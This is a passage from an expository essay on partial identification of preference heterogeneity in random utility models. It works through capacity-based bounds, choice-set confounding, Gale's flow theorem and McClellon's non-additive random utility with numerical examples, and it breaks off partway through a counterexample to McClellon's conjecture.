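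Information about the order helps a lot. If a website shuffles its listings so that all six orders are equally likely, shoppers with threshold 1 split equally among the three products, and those with threshold 2 split equally between the two better ones. Because the worst product has 20% of sales, 60% of shoppers must have threshold 1. The other two market shares imply that 20% of shoppers have each of the two higher thresholds.

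With contamination of ε = 0.2 around the uniform distribution over orders, between 26.7% and 46.7% of people with threshold 1 buy the worst product. They therefore make up between 43% (0.2/0.467) and 75% (0.2/0.267) of the population.

These numbers depend on the list of thresholds. If the list included a threshold of 4, people with that threshold would always take the last product they saw. Like people with threshold 1, they could end up with any product, and under random ordering both groups would buy each product equally often. Market shares could not separate the two groups, so the 20% would be a lower bound on the two combined.

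### Effort, when the analyst knows only the possible outputs

Epstein and Patel's third example is about worker effort rather than choice from a menu. Workers with the same education and experience produce different amounts, partly because some try harder and partly for other reasons. The analyst wants to know how many work hard.

She could treat "everything else" as the menu, but then she would need a production function that gives the output for each level of effort and each state of the other factors. This is a lot to ask if she cannot even list those factors. Epstein and Patel therefore offer a version of the theorem that starts one step later. For each effort level d, the analyst directly specifies a set of distributions over outputs, which must be the core of a convex capacity β_d. A mixture Q then rationalizes the observed outputs exactly when

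λ(K) ≥ Σ_d Q(d) β_d(K) for every set K of outputs

In the original theorem, β_d came from a capacity on menus. Here the analyst specifies β_d directly, and the proof needs only the averaging step.

Suppose low effort yields an output of 0 or 1, high effort yields 1 or 2, and the analyst knows nothing more. If 30% of workers produce 0, 50% produce 1 and 20% produce 2, two inequalities bound the share who made a high effort. Low effort always yields an output in {0, 1}, so at most 80% of workers made a low effort. High effort always yields an output in {1, 2}, so at most 70% made a high effort. The high-effort share is therefore between 20% and 70%. Workers who produced 2 must have made a high effort and those who produced 0 a low effort, but those who produced 1 could have made either.

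The range narrows if the analyst also knows that at least half of the high-effort workers produce 2. Then β_high({2}) is 0.5 instead of 0, and the inequality for {2} becomes 0.2 ≥ 0.5Q(high), so the share of high effort is at most 0.4.

### How people react to news

Epstein and Patel's 2024 draft contains another application, which their 2026 article omits. People start with a common prior about whether some event will happen, receive information, and end up with different beliefs. The analyst observes only the distribution of those final beliefs. The draft allows people to differ in how they update, whereas economists usually assume that everyone uses Bayes' rule and attribute all disagreement to information.

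It expresses beliefs as log odds, because a Bayesian's log odds change by exactly the strength of the signal (the log of its likelihood ratio). An experiment, E, is a distribution over signal strengths. An updating rule with bias κ gives a mixture of beliefs, with weight 1 − κ on the Bayesian distribution and weight κ on the prior. Bayesian updating has κ = 0. A positive κ means underreaction, up to κ = 1, where people ignore the signal. A negative κ means that beliefs move more often than they would under Bayesian updating.

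The analyst specifies the possible experiments as the core of a convex capacity ν on signal strengths. If x⁰ is the prior log odds, the condition becomes

λ(K) ≥ (1 − κ_Q) ν(K − x⁰) + κ_Q 1[x⁰ ∈ K]

for every set K of final beliefs. Here K − x⁰ is the set of signal strengths that would take a Bayesian into K, and κ_Q is the average bias in the population. Only the average enters. A population in which everybody has a bias of 0.3 fits the data exactly when one with 70% Bayesians and 30% who ignore the news does.

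Suppose the prior is one half and signals can double the odds, halve them or leave them unchanged. The analyst knows that between 10% and 20% of people received no news, but not which way the rest should have moved. She finds that 40% of people still hold the prior belief and that 30% have moved in each direction. At least 80% had reason to move and only 60% did, so 0.6 ≥ 0.8(1 − κ_Q) and the average bias is at least 0.25. The inequality for the prior belief is 0.4 ≥ 0.1(1 − κ_Q) + κ_Q, so the average bias is at most 1/3. This range excludes zero, so Bayesian updating cannot explain these beliefs under any experiment she allows.

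The family of updating rules is narrow, however. Underreaction here means staying at the prior too often. The family excludes someone who responds to every signal but moves only half as far as a Bayesian, although many people would call that underreaction too. According to the draft, the theorem also covers other updating rules if the sets of belief distributions they generate are cores of convex capacities.

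### When there are too many inequalities to list

Each of these examples has three outcomes and therefore six inequalities. Ten outcomes give 1,022 inequalities, twenty give more than a million, and thirty give more than a billion. *Partial Identification in Nonseparable Binary Response Models with Endogenous Regressors* (2021) identifies computer memory as the obstacle, because it cannot hold the whole list of inequalities.

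Many of the inequalities are redundant because the others imply them. In Epstein and Patel's example, the menus are {a}, {a, b} and {a, b, c}. Everyone might have to buy a, so the inequalities for sets that exclude a always hold, which leaves three of the six.

*Selecting Inequalities for Sharp Identification in Models with Set-Valued Predictions* (Luo, Ponomarev and Wang, 2025) shows exactly which inequalities an analyst can drop when the possible outcomes form a random set, as they do under ignorance and contamination. An inequality can be redundant in two ways.

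The first is that K splits into two separate parts, and everybody who is sure to buy within K is sure to buy within one of the parts. Adding the inequalities for the parts then gives the inequality for K. Among the satisficing shoppers, for example, only those with threshold 3 are sure to buy from {1, 3}, and they always buy product 3. The inequality for {3} therefore makes the one for {1, 3} unnecessary.

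The second way involves two larger sets that overlap exactly in K and together contain every alternative. If, for each person, one of these sets is certain to contain their choice, the inequalities for the two sets imply the one for K. Suppose the workers include a third group, with medium effort, who always produce 1. The inequality for {1} limits this group to 50%. The inequality for {0, 1} limits low and medium effort together to 80%, and the one for {1, 2} limits medium and high effort together to 70%. Adding these last two inequalities counts the medium group twice and everyone else once, so 1 + Q(medium) ≤ 1.5, which gives the same 50% limit.

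Luo and colleagues prove that the only other cases are trivial. They also give an algorithm that builds the shortest sufficient list without checking every candidate. In a model of a firm that decides in each of ten periods whether to be in a market, the algorithm reduces about 10⁶¹⁶ inequalities to 3,070. The shortest list can still be long, with about a million inequalities out of 10¹⁹ in a model of six competing firms that each decide whether to enter a market.

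Sometimes the structure of preferences leaves only a few inequalities to check. Barseghyan and colleagues consider products that everyone would arrange in the same order, such as insurance deductibles from low to high, and people who differ only in risk aversion. With five deductibles and menus of at least four, a person buys one of her two favourites, which are always next to each other in the order. Six inequalities are then enough, three for groups of deductibles at the low end and three for groups at the high end.

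The analyst can also avoid the list altogether by adding variables. Let y(d, a) be the share of the population that uses rule d and buys a. Under contamination, Q fits the data if and only if there are non-negative numbers y(d, a) such that

Σ_a y(d, a) = Q(d) for every rule d

Σ_d y(d, a) = λ(a) for every alternative a

y(d, a) ≥ (1 − ε) p̂_d(a) Q(d) for every d and a

and y(d, a) = 0 if rule d never picks a. Here p̂_d(a) is the probability that rule d picks a under the focal menu distribution. All these conditions are linear in Q and y together, so the analyst can maximize or minimize any share subject to them. With 20 alternatives and 50 rules, she has 1,000 extra variables and 70 equations in place of a million inequalities.

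The analyst can also see from the solution which rule's users buy each brand. When rule 1 has its maximum share of 87.5% in the three-brand example, its users account for all sales of b and for 57.5 percentage points of brand a's 60% share. Rule 3's users account for all sales of c and the remaining 2.5 points of brand a's share.

If the extra variables are instead the shares of people who use rule d and face menu A, the method works for any Π_d described by linear inequalities, whether or not it passes the convexity test. In the earlier example with two audits of three menus, no average of the audits could produce sales of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, but those sales satisfied the theorem's inequalities. The linear program correctly has no solution for them.

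For a fixed Q, the same calculation is an optimal transport problem, as Galichon and Henry observed. The analyst assigns people from rules to alternatives, at a cost of zero if the rule might pick that alternative and one otherwise. Under complete ignorance, Q fits the data if and only if the minimum total cost is zero.

The analyst can also add inequalities only as she needs them. In the three-brand example with ε = 0.2, maximizing Q(1) with no inequalities gives Q = (1, 0, 0), which violates only the inequality for {a, b}. Adding that inequality and solving again gives (0.875, 0, 0.125), which satisfies all six, so she can stop. In larger problems, finding a violated inequality means searching over all sets K. But when the capacities are convex, the gap between the two sides of the inequality is a submodular function of K, which efficient algorithms can minimize. Luo and colleagues put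 the worst-case time for one such search at the sixth power of the number of outcomes, which eventually grows far more slowly than the number of sets.

None of these methods reduces the number of rules, which is in the millions for the preference orderings of ten brands. But under complete ignorance, the analyst can merge rules that have the same set of possible purchases, because the analyst cannot tell them apart from the data. If every menu contains at least nine of the ten brands, only a person's two favourites matter, and there are 45 possible pairs.

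### Mistakes in using the bounds

With ε = 0.2, the three rules have shares of 0.7 to 0.875, 0 to 0.25, and 0 to 0.167. Each end of a range comes from a separate linear program and usually requires a different menu distribution, so shares chosen from the three ranges may not be possible together. The upper ends, for example, sum to almost 1.3. Even shares that sum to one can be inconsistent with the data. The mixture (0.75, 0.1, 0.15) lies within all three ranges, but it implies that c has at least 11% of sales, when it has 10%.

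An analyst can make the same mistake when adding shares. Suppose she wants to know what share of people prefer a to b, that is, follow rule 1 or rule 3. Adding the lower bounds on the two shares gives at least 70%, but minimizing Q(1) + Q(3) directly gives 75%, because rule 2 never has more than 25%. She should always make the quantity she cares about the objective of the program.

The data do not favor the midpoint of a range either. For rule 1, the midpoint is about 0.79 and the solution with uniform menus is 0.77, but the data do not make either value more likely than 0.71. To call some mixtures more plausible than others, an analyst must also assume which menu distributions are plausible.

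Another common shortcut is to check only single alternatives. In the three-brand example, this allows rule 1 any share from 0.64 to 1. A share of 1 is impossible, because people who follow rule 1 never buy c and some people bought it. Molinari calls a set that contains the identified set and possibly other values an outer region. She notes that outer regions are simpler and sometimes answer the question, but can give less useful predictions and make a wrong model harder to detect. Luo and colleagues add that a very narrow outer region may be a sign that the model is wrong, so an analyst should not take it as evidence of precision.

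The analyst can safely delete an inequality for good only if the others imply it for all sales figures and all values of ε. With ε = 0.2, the inequality for {a} holds for every mixture, so deleting it changes nothing. With ε = 0.1, it becomes 0.675Q(1) + 0.225Q(3) ≤ 0.6 and helps determine the largest possible share of rule 1, which is 0.851 with the inequality and would be 0.854 without it.

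## When menus are observed but depend on preferences

A record of every menu would remove much of the analyst's uncertainty, but she still would not know why each person faced that menu. Wang shows how much this matters with a food-delivery platform that lists a sushi restaurant, a, and a pizzeria, b. A third restaurant, c, has just joined and serves expensive sushi that nobody orders online. Half of the customers love sushi and rank the restaurants abc, while the other half love pizza and rank them bac.

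The platform shows the new restaurant mainly to customers whose past orders suggest they like sushi. Sushi lovers see all three restaurants 90% of the time and only a and b the other 10%. For pizza lovers, these percentages are reversed. Out of 100 customers, 50 see {a, b}, and 5 of them are sushi lovers, so ρ(a|{a, b}) = 0.1. The other 50 see {a, b, c}, and 45 of them are sushi lovers, so ρ(a|{a, b, c}) = 0.9.

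The share of a is nine times as high when c is on the menu, although nobody orders c. No customer in the example would change her order if c were added or removed, but the pattern resembles a decoy effect, in which an inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive.

In *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021) had already found the same problem in surveys of travel in San Francisco that researchers often use to study departures from rational choice. Of 1,661 commuters who could drive alone, share a car or take public transport, 72% drove alone. Among 829 who could also cycle, 83% drove alone, which violates regularity. But the menus depended on the respondents' circumstances. Walking, for example, counted as an option only for people who lived within four miles of their destination, and driving only for those with a licence and a car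 in the household. Once Tomlinson and colleagues let tastes vary with the respondents' characteristics, allowing the rest of the menu to influence choices no longer improved the model's fit significantly.

In their third dataset, of hotel bookings on Expedia, however, the apparent influence of the menu remained strong after the same adjustment. The influence may be real, or the recorded characteristics, such as the number of children in the party, may be too weakly related to people's taste in hotels.

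### Any records fit some rational population

A cell is a menu A paired with an alternative a chosen from it. Its mass, μ(A)ρ(a|A), is the share of the population that faced A and chose a. Wang proves that if menus may depend on preferences, any set of cell masses could have come from a population in which everyone maximizes a preference ordering.

The proof constructs such a population. For each cell, pick any ordering that ranks a first among the alternatives in X, and let a share μ(A)ρ(a|A) of the population have that ordering and face menu A. These people choose a, because their favourite is on the menu. The shares sum to one over all the cells and to μ(A) over the cells for menu A. Among the people who face A, a fraction ρ(a|A) therefore choose a, so the population reproduces the records exactly. In the delivery example, assigning abc to the cells where people ordered a and bac to those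 where they ordered b gives the two groups of customers that Wang started with.

Tomlinson and colleagues had proved a similar theorem for people who choose according to a logit model, in which better options are more likely to be chosen, but not certain to be. Their construction gives each menu its own type of person, who never sees any other menu.

Violations of regularity or the Block–Marschak inequalities are evidence against preference maximization in an experiment with randomly assigned menus, but not in records from a delivery platform or an insurance broker, however large the violations are. This holds for every possible pattern, not only for the 90% cyclical majorities in the earlier example of three groups with stable preferences.

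The theorem does not show that the customers are rational, since a population of people who fall for decoys could produce the same records. It also does not apply if the analyst can follow individuals. A customer who picks a over b from one menu and b over a from another is not maximizing a single stable ordering, whoever chose her menus.

### The share if everyone faced the same menu

If the observed frequencies mix tastes with selection, the analyst needs another quantity to study. Wang proposes the counterfactual choice share, the share of the whole population that would choose a if everyone faced A:

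ρ*(a|A) = Σ_d Q(d) 1[d(A) = a]

Here d ranges over preference orderings. The random utility model assumes that the share ρ*(a|A) equals the observed frequency ρ(a|A). On the delivery platform, ρ*(a|{a, b}) and ρ*(a|{a, b, c}) are both 0.5, while the observed frequencies are 0.1 and 0.9.

The analyst needs the menu frequencies, μ, to learn about ρ*, but the standard tests ignore them. Suppose 90% of the people who see all three restaurants choose a. If everyone saw that menu, at least 90% of the population must prefer a to b. If only 1% of the population saw it, those choices show only that at least 0.9% of the population prefers a to b, and the 99% who didn't see it could have any preferences.

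### Shipping people to cells

The analyst wants to find every mixture Q that could have produced the records. Wang treats this as a transport problem. The supply at each ordering d is Q(d), the mass of people with that ordering, and the demand at each cell is its observed mass. An ordering can supply a cell only if a person with that ordering would make the cell's choice from the cell's menu. A mixture fits the records if and only if some shipping plan uses up every supply and meets every demand.

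| Menu | Choice | Mass of the cell | Orderings that can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | a | 0.05 | abc, acb, cab |
| {a, b} | b | 0.45 | bac, bca, cba |
| {a, b, c} | a | 0.45 | abc, acb |
| {a, b, c} | b | 0.05 | bac, bca |
| {a, b, c} | c | 0 | cab, cba |

A theorem from Gale (1957), in *A Theorem on Flows in Networks*, tells the analyst when such a plan exists without requiring her to find it. For every collection E of cells, the total demand of the cells must not exceed the total supply of the orderings that can serve at least one of them:

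Σ_{(A,a)∈E} μ(A)ρ(a|A) ≤ Q({d : d(A) = a for some (A, a) in E})

For example, a mixture with 60% abc and 40% bac fails. The two cells in which people chose b have a total frequency of 0.5, but only 0.4 of the population could have made those choices.

The condition is clearly necessary. Gale proves that it is sufficient using the minimum cut theorem of Ford and Fulkerson, by which the largest flow through a network equals the capacity of its narrowest bottleneck. The argument here works by rerouting people. Suppose the best plan leaves some cell short. Every ordering that could serve that cell must already be fully used, since otherwise the analyst could send more people there. Some people with those orderings may be going to other cells, so we group those cells with the short one. The orderings that could serve the added cells must also be fully used, since otherwise she could send their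 spare people to those cells and redirect others to the short one.

She continues until there are no more cells to add. Everyone whose ordering can serve the collection is now assigned to it, and the collection still needs more people. Its demand therefore exceeds the supply available to it, which violates the inequality.

Gale's theorem holds for general networks with a limit on each route, and Hall's marriage theorem is a special case. Gale also notes that if the supplies, demands and limits are whole numbers, a whole-number plan exists. An analyst with 100 orders and 100 customers therefore never has to split a customer between two cells.

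### Bounds from adding up frequencies

With ten restaurants and every menu in the records, there are 5,120 cells, 2⁵¹²⁰ collections of cells to check, and more than three million orderings. Wang avoids going through all the collections or orderings by working with sets of orderings. For a set R of orderings, let r(R) be the total mass of the cells that only orderings in R can supply. The people in those cells must have an ordering in R, so Q(R) is at least r(R).

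Requiring this bound for every R is equivalent to requiring Gale's inequalities. For a given R, applying Gale's inequality to all the cells that only R can supply gives the bound. Conversely, for any collection of cells, let R be the set of all orderings that can supply at least one of them. Only R can then supply the cells in the collection, so the bound for R implies Gale's inequality for that collection. The identified set is therefore the core of r.

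The function r is a belief function, and therefore a convex capacity. An order drawn at random from the records narrows the customer's preference ordering down to a set of possible orderings, and r(R) is the probability that this set lies inside R. Unlike the capacities in Epstein and Patel's theorem, r comes entirely from the records.

Because r is convex, some mixture in the core attains each bound. This gives the sharp range for any counterfactual share:

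Σ_{B⊇A} μ(B)ρ(a|B) ≤ ρ*(a|A) ≤ 1 − Σ_{B∋a} Σ_b μ(B)ρ(b|B)

where B ranges over the menus in the records and the last sum is over the alternatives b, other than a, that belong to both A and B. The lower bound counts people who chose a from a menu that contained all of A. Had they faced A itself, they would have chosen a again. The upper bound excludes people who passed over a for another member of A. Everyone else could go either way. Somebody who chose a from a menu that lacked one member of A might have preferred the missing one.

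On the delivery platform, 5% of customers chose a from {a, b} and 45% chose it from the longer menu, so at least half the population prefers a to b. Another 45% and 5% chose b when a was available, so at least half prefers b to a. Both shares must then be exactly 0.5. The other ranges follow in the same way:

| Choice and menu | Observed frequency | Range if everyone faced the menu |
|---|---|---|
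| a from {a, b} | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| b from {a, b} | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| a from {a, b, c} | 0.9 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| b from {a, b, c} | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| c from {a, b, c} | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |

The last range goes above zero even though nobody ordered c, because half the customers never saw it. The records do not rule out that all of them would have liked it best.

Wang concludes that adding c to the menu cannot raise the share of a. This is correct within the model, because ρ* comes from a distribution of orderings and therefore satisfies regularity. The data are not evidence for it, since the same records would give the same ranges if c really worked as a decoy, and the conclusion would then be false. Wang does need the data for the size of the shares, including the finding that adding c would lower a's share by at most five percentage points.

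The ranges are also unusually narrow because every menu on the platform contains both a and b, and every customer chose one of them. In the earlier data with cyclical majorities, each pair is offered to a third of the population, so two thirds of people never choose between a and b. The share that prefers a to b could be anything from 0.3 to 0.967.

### Predicting choices from menus that nobody faced

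The formula also works when A is missing from the records. Older work on the same question assumes that menus are unrelated to tastes. Manski (2007), in *Partial Identification of Counterfactual Choice Probabilities*, uses the observed frequencies to rule out some distributions of types in the population, then works out what the remaining distributions imply for a new menu. The prediction is usually a range because several distributions fit the frequencies.

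Manski (2014) applies this method to taxes. A worker's menu consists of combinations of leisure and after-tax income, and nobody has yet faced the menu that a proposed tax would create. Sometimes a person's own behavior is enough for a prediction. Suppose the current tax takes 15% of the first $50,000 and 25% of the rest, and the proposal is a flat 20%. Both take the same amount from someone who earns $100,000. A person who would earn $150,000 by working full time earns that much by working two thirds of the time. If she now works more than that, she would not drop below two thirds under the flat tax, because it raises her after-tax income at her present choice and lowers it at all the options below two thirds. If she now works less than two thirds of the time, her choice can't be used to predict her response.

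To learn more, Manski assumes that groups with different wages or tax schedules have the same distribution of preferences. This is questionable, since people who care little for leisure may have worked their way into better-paid jobs. Governments could make the assumption true by randomly assigning people to tax schedules, but Manski expects this to be difficult.

*Nonparametric Counterfactuals in Random Utility Models* (Kitamura and Stoye, 2019) extends the method to consumers who divide a budget among goods. It derives sharp bounds on demand at new prices and computes most of them with linear programs. *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices* (Sher, Fox and colleagues, 2011) uses linear programs to bound the distribution of preferences itself.

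A small example shows how much the assumption that menus are unrelated to tastes narrows the analyst's predictions. Suppose people choose only from the pairs in {a, b, c}, and a third of the population faces each pair. Among those offered each pair, 60% choose a over b, 60% choose b over c, and 60% choose c over a. The analyst wants to predict the share who would choose a from all three. Under the assumption, regularity limits each alternative's share to at most 0.4, so a's share is between 0.2 and 0.4.

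If menus may depend on tastes, the lower bound is zero, because no observed menu contains all three alternatives. The upper bound is 2/3, because a third of the population chose *b* or *c* over *a*. With majorities of 90% instead of 60%, no common distribution of orderings fits, so Manski's method cannot make a prediction, but Wang's range is still zero to 2/3.

### Measuring the dependence on tastes

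The ranges for ρ* also reveal something about how menus reach people. Wang defines the steering probability as the chance that a person who would choose a from A actually faces A. It equals

μ(A)ρ(a|A) / ρ*(a|A)

because the numerator is the share of the population that faced A and chose a, and the denominator is the share that would have chosen a. If menus were independent of tastes, this would equal μ(A), which is 0.5 for both menus on the platform. Dividing by the two ends of the range for ρ* gives the sharp range for the steering probability, as long as somebody did choose a from A.

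People who prefer a to b see the short menu with probability exactly 0.1, and people who prefer b to a see it with probability 0.9. Those who like a best of all three see the long menu with probability between 0.9 and 1. The probability is 1 if everyone who ordered a from the short menu prefers c to a. Since even the lower end exceeds 0.5, the analyst can conclude that the platform favours these people when it assigns the long menu. She needs no assumption about the platform's algorithm, but she must assume that customers maximize an ordering. If the platform had assigned menus by tossing a coin and c had worked as a decoy, she would wrongly conclude that it assigned them according to preferences.

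### Combining several markets

With records from several cities, the analyst may be able to determine ρ* exactly. Wang makes two assumptions about how menus reach people. The first is that the same assignment rule operates in every city, although tastes differ. The second is that the chance of seeing menu A depends on a person's ordering only through what she would choose from A. This chance is then a number γ(A, a), which has to be positive, and for each city k

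μ_k(A)ρ_k(a|A) = γ(A, a) ρ*_k(a|A)

The counterfactual shares in a city sum to one. Dividing each cell's mass by γ(A, a) and adding up over the menu must therefore give one in every city, which is a linear equation in the unknowns 1/γ(A, a). In Wang's example, the second city has 30% abc, 40% bac and 30% cab. The equations for {a, b} in the first two cities are

0.05/γ(a) + 0.45/γ(b) = 1

0.06/γ(a) + 0.36/γ(b) = 1

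The only solution is γ(a) = 0.1 and γ(b) = 0.9, which is the rule the platform uses. The counterfactual share of a in the second city is then 0.06/0.1 = 0.6. Records from that city alone would have given a range of 0.33 to 0.6, because 27% of its customers ordered c, which doesn't show how they rank a and b.

In general, the solution is unique if there are at least as many cities as alternatives on the menu and the cities' counterfactual shares are linearly independent. The three-restaurant menu needs a third city, and a feed of ten restaurants would need ten cities with tastes that differ enough.

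Wang argues that it is natural to assume a common rule when one company serves all the cities, since a rule that works in one city is worth using in others. The assumption would fail if the company ran different experiments in different cities. More generally, it is doubtful because the method requires cities with different tastes, and those differences might lead a company to change its rule. Wang's own examples of menus that depend on preferences include shops that adapt their assortments to local demand.

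Small departures from a common rule can produce large errors in the implied shares. Suppose that in the second city the platform shows the short menu to people who prefer a to b with probability 0.15 instead of 0.1. The first mass in the second equation becomes 0.09, and the solution is γ(a) = 0.25 and γ(b) = 0.5625. Both are possible probabilities, but the implied share of a is 0.2 in the first city, where the true share is 0.5, and 0.36 in the second, where it is 0.6.

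The analyst could catch this error in two ways. One is to check the first city's records, which fix the share at 0.5 on their own, although the second city's records would not have ruled out 0.36. The other is to add a third city. In Wang's third city, which has 20% abc, 70% bac and 10% cab, the wrong solution would make the two shares sum to 1.24. Each city beyond the minimum adds another such check. A failed check shows that at least one assumption is wrong, but not which one.

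The second assumption seems harder to defend. Suppose some customers have the ordering cba. Their past orders were for pizza, so the platform in the example would usually show them the short menu, while it would usually show the long menu to customers with the ordering cab. But the assumption requires the platform to show the long menu to both groups equally often, because both would choose c from it.

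No other rule that depends on tastes would satisfy the assumption either. Everyone sees one of the two menus, so if the groups see the long menu equally often, they also see the short one equally often. From the short menu, one group would choose a and the other b. By the assumption, everyone who prefers a to b must then see the short menu as often as everyone who prefers b to a, so the assignment is independent of tastes. This does not happen in Wang's three cities because everyone there who likes c best ranks a second.

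An analyst who knows what information the platform used can estimate the probability of each menu from the customer's characteristics, as Tomlinson and colleagues do, and give more weight to customers who saw a menu that was unlikely for them. The weighted data resemble data with randomly assigned menus. In the Expedia bookings, weighting greatly reduced the apparent dislike of high prices. That dislike had looked stronger because the site tends to show people hotels that suit them, and among suitable hotels they take the cheapest. The method requires that every menu be possible for every kind of customer, and that the recorded characteristics capture everything that connects menus with tastes. The second condition is more believable when an algorithm with known inputs chooses the menus than when shoppers assemble their own by browsing.

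## Putting non-additive weights on preferences instead

If choice frequencies from randomly assigned menus violate a Block–Marschak inequality, no ordinary mixture of preference orderings explains them, so the analyst has to give up an assumption. She could allow rules that do not maximize an ordering. McClellon (2015), in *Non-Additive Random Utility Functions*, keeps the orderings but drops the requirement that their weights be additive.

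Let N(a, A) be the set of orderings that rank a first among the members of menu A. In the random utility model, ρ(a|A) = Q(N(a, A)), where Q is a probability distribution. McClellon replaces Q with a capacity w on the set of all orderings, so that

ρ(a|A) = w(N(a, A))

for every menu A and every a in A. The weight of two separate groups of orderings together then need not be the sum of their weights.

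Epstein and Patel put their capacities on menus to represent the analyst's doubt about who faced which menu. Their Q remains an ordinary distribution, so if 20% of people follow rule 2 and 10% follow rule 3, then 30% follow one or the other. Wang's function r assigns numbers to sets of orderings, but those numbers are lower bounds on an ordinary Q. In McClellon's model, the capacity may have no underlying Q.

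### Regularity is the whole condition

McClellon proves that some capacity on orderings represents the choice frequencies if and only if they satisfy regularity. Regularity is necessary for the same reason as with ordinary mixtures. If menu B contains menu A, then N(a, B) is a subset of N(a, A) and cannot have more weight.

For the converse, we have to build a capacity from frequencies that satisfy regularity. The data fix the weight of each set N(a, A). For any set R of orderings, define

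w(R) = the largest ρ(a|A) for which N(a, A) lies inside R

and let w(R) be zero if R contains no such set. A larger R contains at least as many of these sets, so w never falls as R grows. The set of all orderings has weight one, because everyone chooses the only member of a one-item menu.

We still need to check that w agrees with the data. N(a, A) contains itself, so its weight is at least ρ(a|A). The weight would be higher only if N(a, A) also contained some N(b, B) with a higher frequency. Suppose N(a, A) contains N(b, B), and A has at least two members. Then b must be a, because otherwise an ordering with b first and a last would rank b best in B but not a best in A. B must also contain all of A, because if some z in A were missing from B, an ordering with z first and a second would rank a best in B but not in A. By regularity, ρ(a|B) is then no higher than ρ(a|A), so w(N(a, A)) = ρ(a|A).

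This w is the minimal capacity that represents the data, because any such capacity must give R at least the weight of each N(a, A) contained in R. The maximal capacity gives R the smallest ρ(a|A) among the sets N(a, A) that contain R.

### Four alternatives with no ordinary mixture

Suppose there are four alternatives, a, b, c and d. Each gets a quarter of the choices from the full menu and half from any pair. From any three, the alphabetically first gets half and the other two a quarter each. No share rises as a menu grows, so regularity holds. But a has the same shares on the menus containing both a and b as in the earlier example, so q(a, {a, b}) is again −0.25 and the random utility model fails. The construction above still gives a capacity that reproduces every frequency.

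| Set of orderings | Minimal capacity | Maximal capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Any single ordering | 0 | 0.25 |
| a is best of all four | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| a or b is best of all four | 0.5 | 1 |
| c or d is best of all four | 0.25 | 1 |
| a is best in {a, b, c}, in {a, b, d}, or in both | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a is better than b | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The minimal and maximal capacities both match the data perfectly, but they give single orderings very different weights. The smallest sets whose weights the data determine contain six orderings, such as the six that rank a first. The minimal capacity therefore gives each single ordering zero weight, although the set of all 24 has weight one. Under the maximal capacity, the weights on the 24 single orderings sum to six.

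Ordinary mixtures are often not unique with four or more alternatives, as McClellon also shows in *Unique Random Utility Representations* (2015), but a capacity can fail to be unique even with three. In the three-brand data with choices from every menu, an ordinary mixture must give the ordering abc a weight of 0.6, while a capacity could give it any weight from 0 to 0.6.

The minimal capacity also gives a weight of only 0.25 to the orderings that rank c or d first, although half the choices from the full set are c or d. McClellon proves that regularity is also enough for a superadditive capacity, one in which two non-overlapping groups of orderings together have at least the sum of their weights. In this capacity, w(R) is the largest total frequency of any collection of non-overlapping sets N(a, A) inside R. The orderings that rank c first and those that rank d first do not overlap, so together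 they now get 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

The total cannot exceed one. If two sets N(a, A) and N(b, B) do not overlap, a and b must differ, and A and B must each contain both. For example, if b were missing from A, an ordering with b first and a second would belong to both sets. The chosen alternatives in a non-overlapping collection therefore all appear in each of its menus. By regularity, each frequency is no higher than it would be on the menu of just these alternatives, where the frequencies sum to one.

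### From regularity to the higher inequalities

Superadditivity is weaker than convexity, and no convex capacity fits the four-alternative data. Let C be the set of orderings that rank a best in {a, b, c}, and D the set of orderings that rank a best in {a, b, d}. Each has weight 0.5, and their intersection, the set of orderings that rank a best of all four, has weight 0.25. Their union contains C and lies inside the set of orderings that rank a above b, so its weight must also be 0.5. Convexity requires the weights of the union and the intersection to sum to at least 1, but they sum to 0.75.

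The same argument works for any menu that leaves out exactly two alternatives. McClellon extends it to menus that leave out more by using stronger versions of convexity. A capacity is monotone of order 3 if, for any three sets,

w(C ∪ D ∪ E) ≥ w(C) + w(D) + w(E) − w(C ∩ D) − w(C ∩ E) − w(D ∩ E) + w(C ∩ D ∩ E)

For a probability, this inequality holds with equality and is the usual formula for the probability of a union, which avoids counting overlaps twice. The order-K condition extends the inequality to K sets, and convexity is the order-2 case.

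Suppose there are five alternatives, a to e, and C, D and E are the sets of orderings that rank a best in {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {a, b, e}. Each pairwise intersection contains the orderings that rank a best in a menu of four, and the triple intersection contains those that rank it best of all five. Every ordering in C, D or E ranks a above b. Monotonicity of order 3 therefore requires ρ(a|{a, b}) to be at least the sum of a's shares in the three menus of three, minus the sum of its shares in the three menus of four, plus its share in the full set. This is the Block–Marschak inequality for q(a, {a, b}). McClellon proves more generally that a menu's Block–Marschak inequalities are necessary for a capacity of order K if the menu leaves out K alternatives.

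With n alternatives, a capacity of order n − 2 therefore implies the inequalities for every menu of two or more. The inequalities for one-item menus then follow, as they did with three alternatives, so by Falmagne's theorem an ordinary mixture fits the data. Belief functions are monotone of every order, so they explain no choice frequencies that the random utility model cannot.

This also has a direct proof for belief functions. Here the randomly drawn set is a set of orderings, and w(N(a, A)) is the probability that every ordering in it ranks a best in A. At each menu these probabilities must sum to one over the alternatives, as the choice frequencies do, so the orderings in a drawn set must always agree on the best member of every menu, including every pair. Two orderings that agree on every pair are the same, so each drawn set contains a single ordering and the belief function is an ordinary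 probability.

### McClellon's conjecture

McClellon conjectured which frequencies a convex capacity can represent. The proposed condition, in addition to regularity, is that for every menu A containing a, and all sets B and C of alternatives,

ρ(a|A) − ρ(a|A ∪ B) − ρ(a|A ∪ C) + ρ(a|A ∪ B ∪ C) ≥ 0

Convexity implies this condition by the same argument as in the four-alternative example. McClellon could not prove the conjecture, and the condition is not sufficient once there are five alternatives.

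Convexity alone brings back the random utility model. As Epstein and Patel note, every convex capacity has a non-empty core. Any probability p in the core of w gives each N(a, A) at least the weight ρ(a|A). For a fixed menu A, these sets divide up all the orderings, so the values of p sum to one, as do the choice frequencies. Each value must therefore equal its frequency, which makes p an ordinary mixture that reproduces the data. So order 2 is enough, where McClellon's corollary requires order n − 2.

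To refute the conjecture, we need frequencies that satisfy its condition but have no ordinary mixture. Suppose the five alternatives share the choices equally on every menu except {a, b}, where a gets 44% and b gets 56%. The tightest case of the condition that involves a's lower share is

0.44 − 1/3 − 1/3 + 1/4 ≈ 0.02

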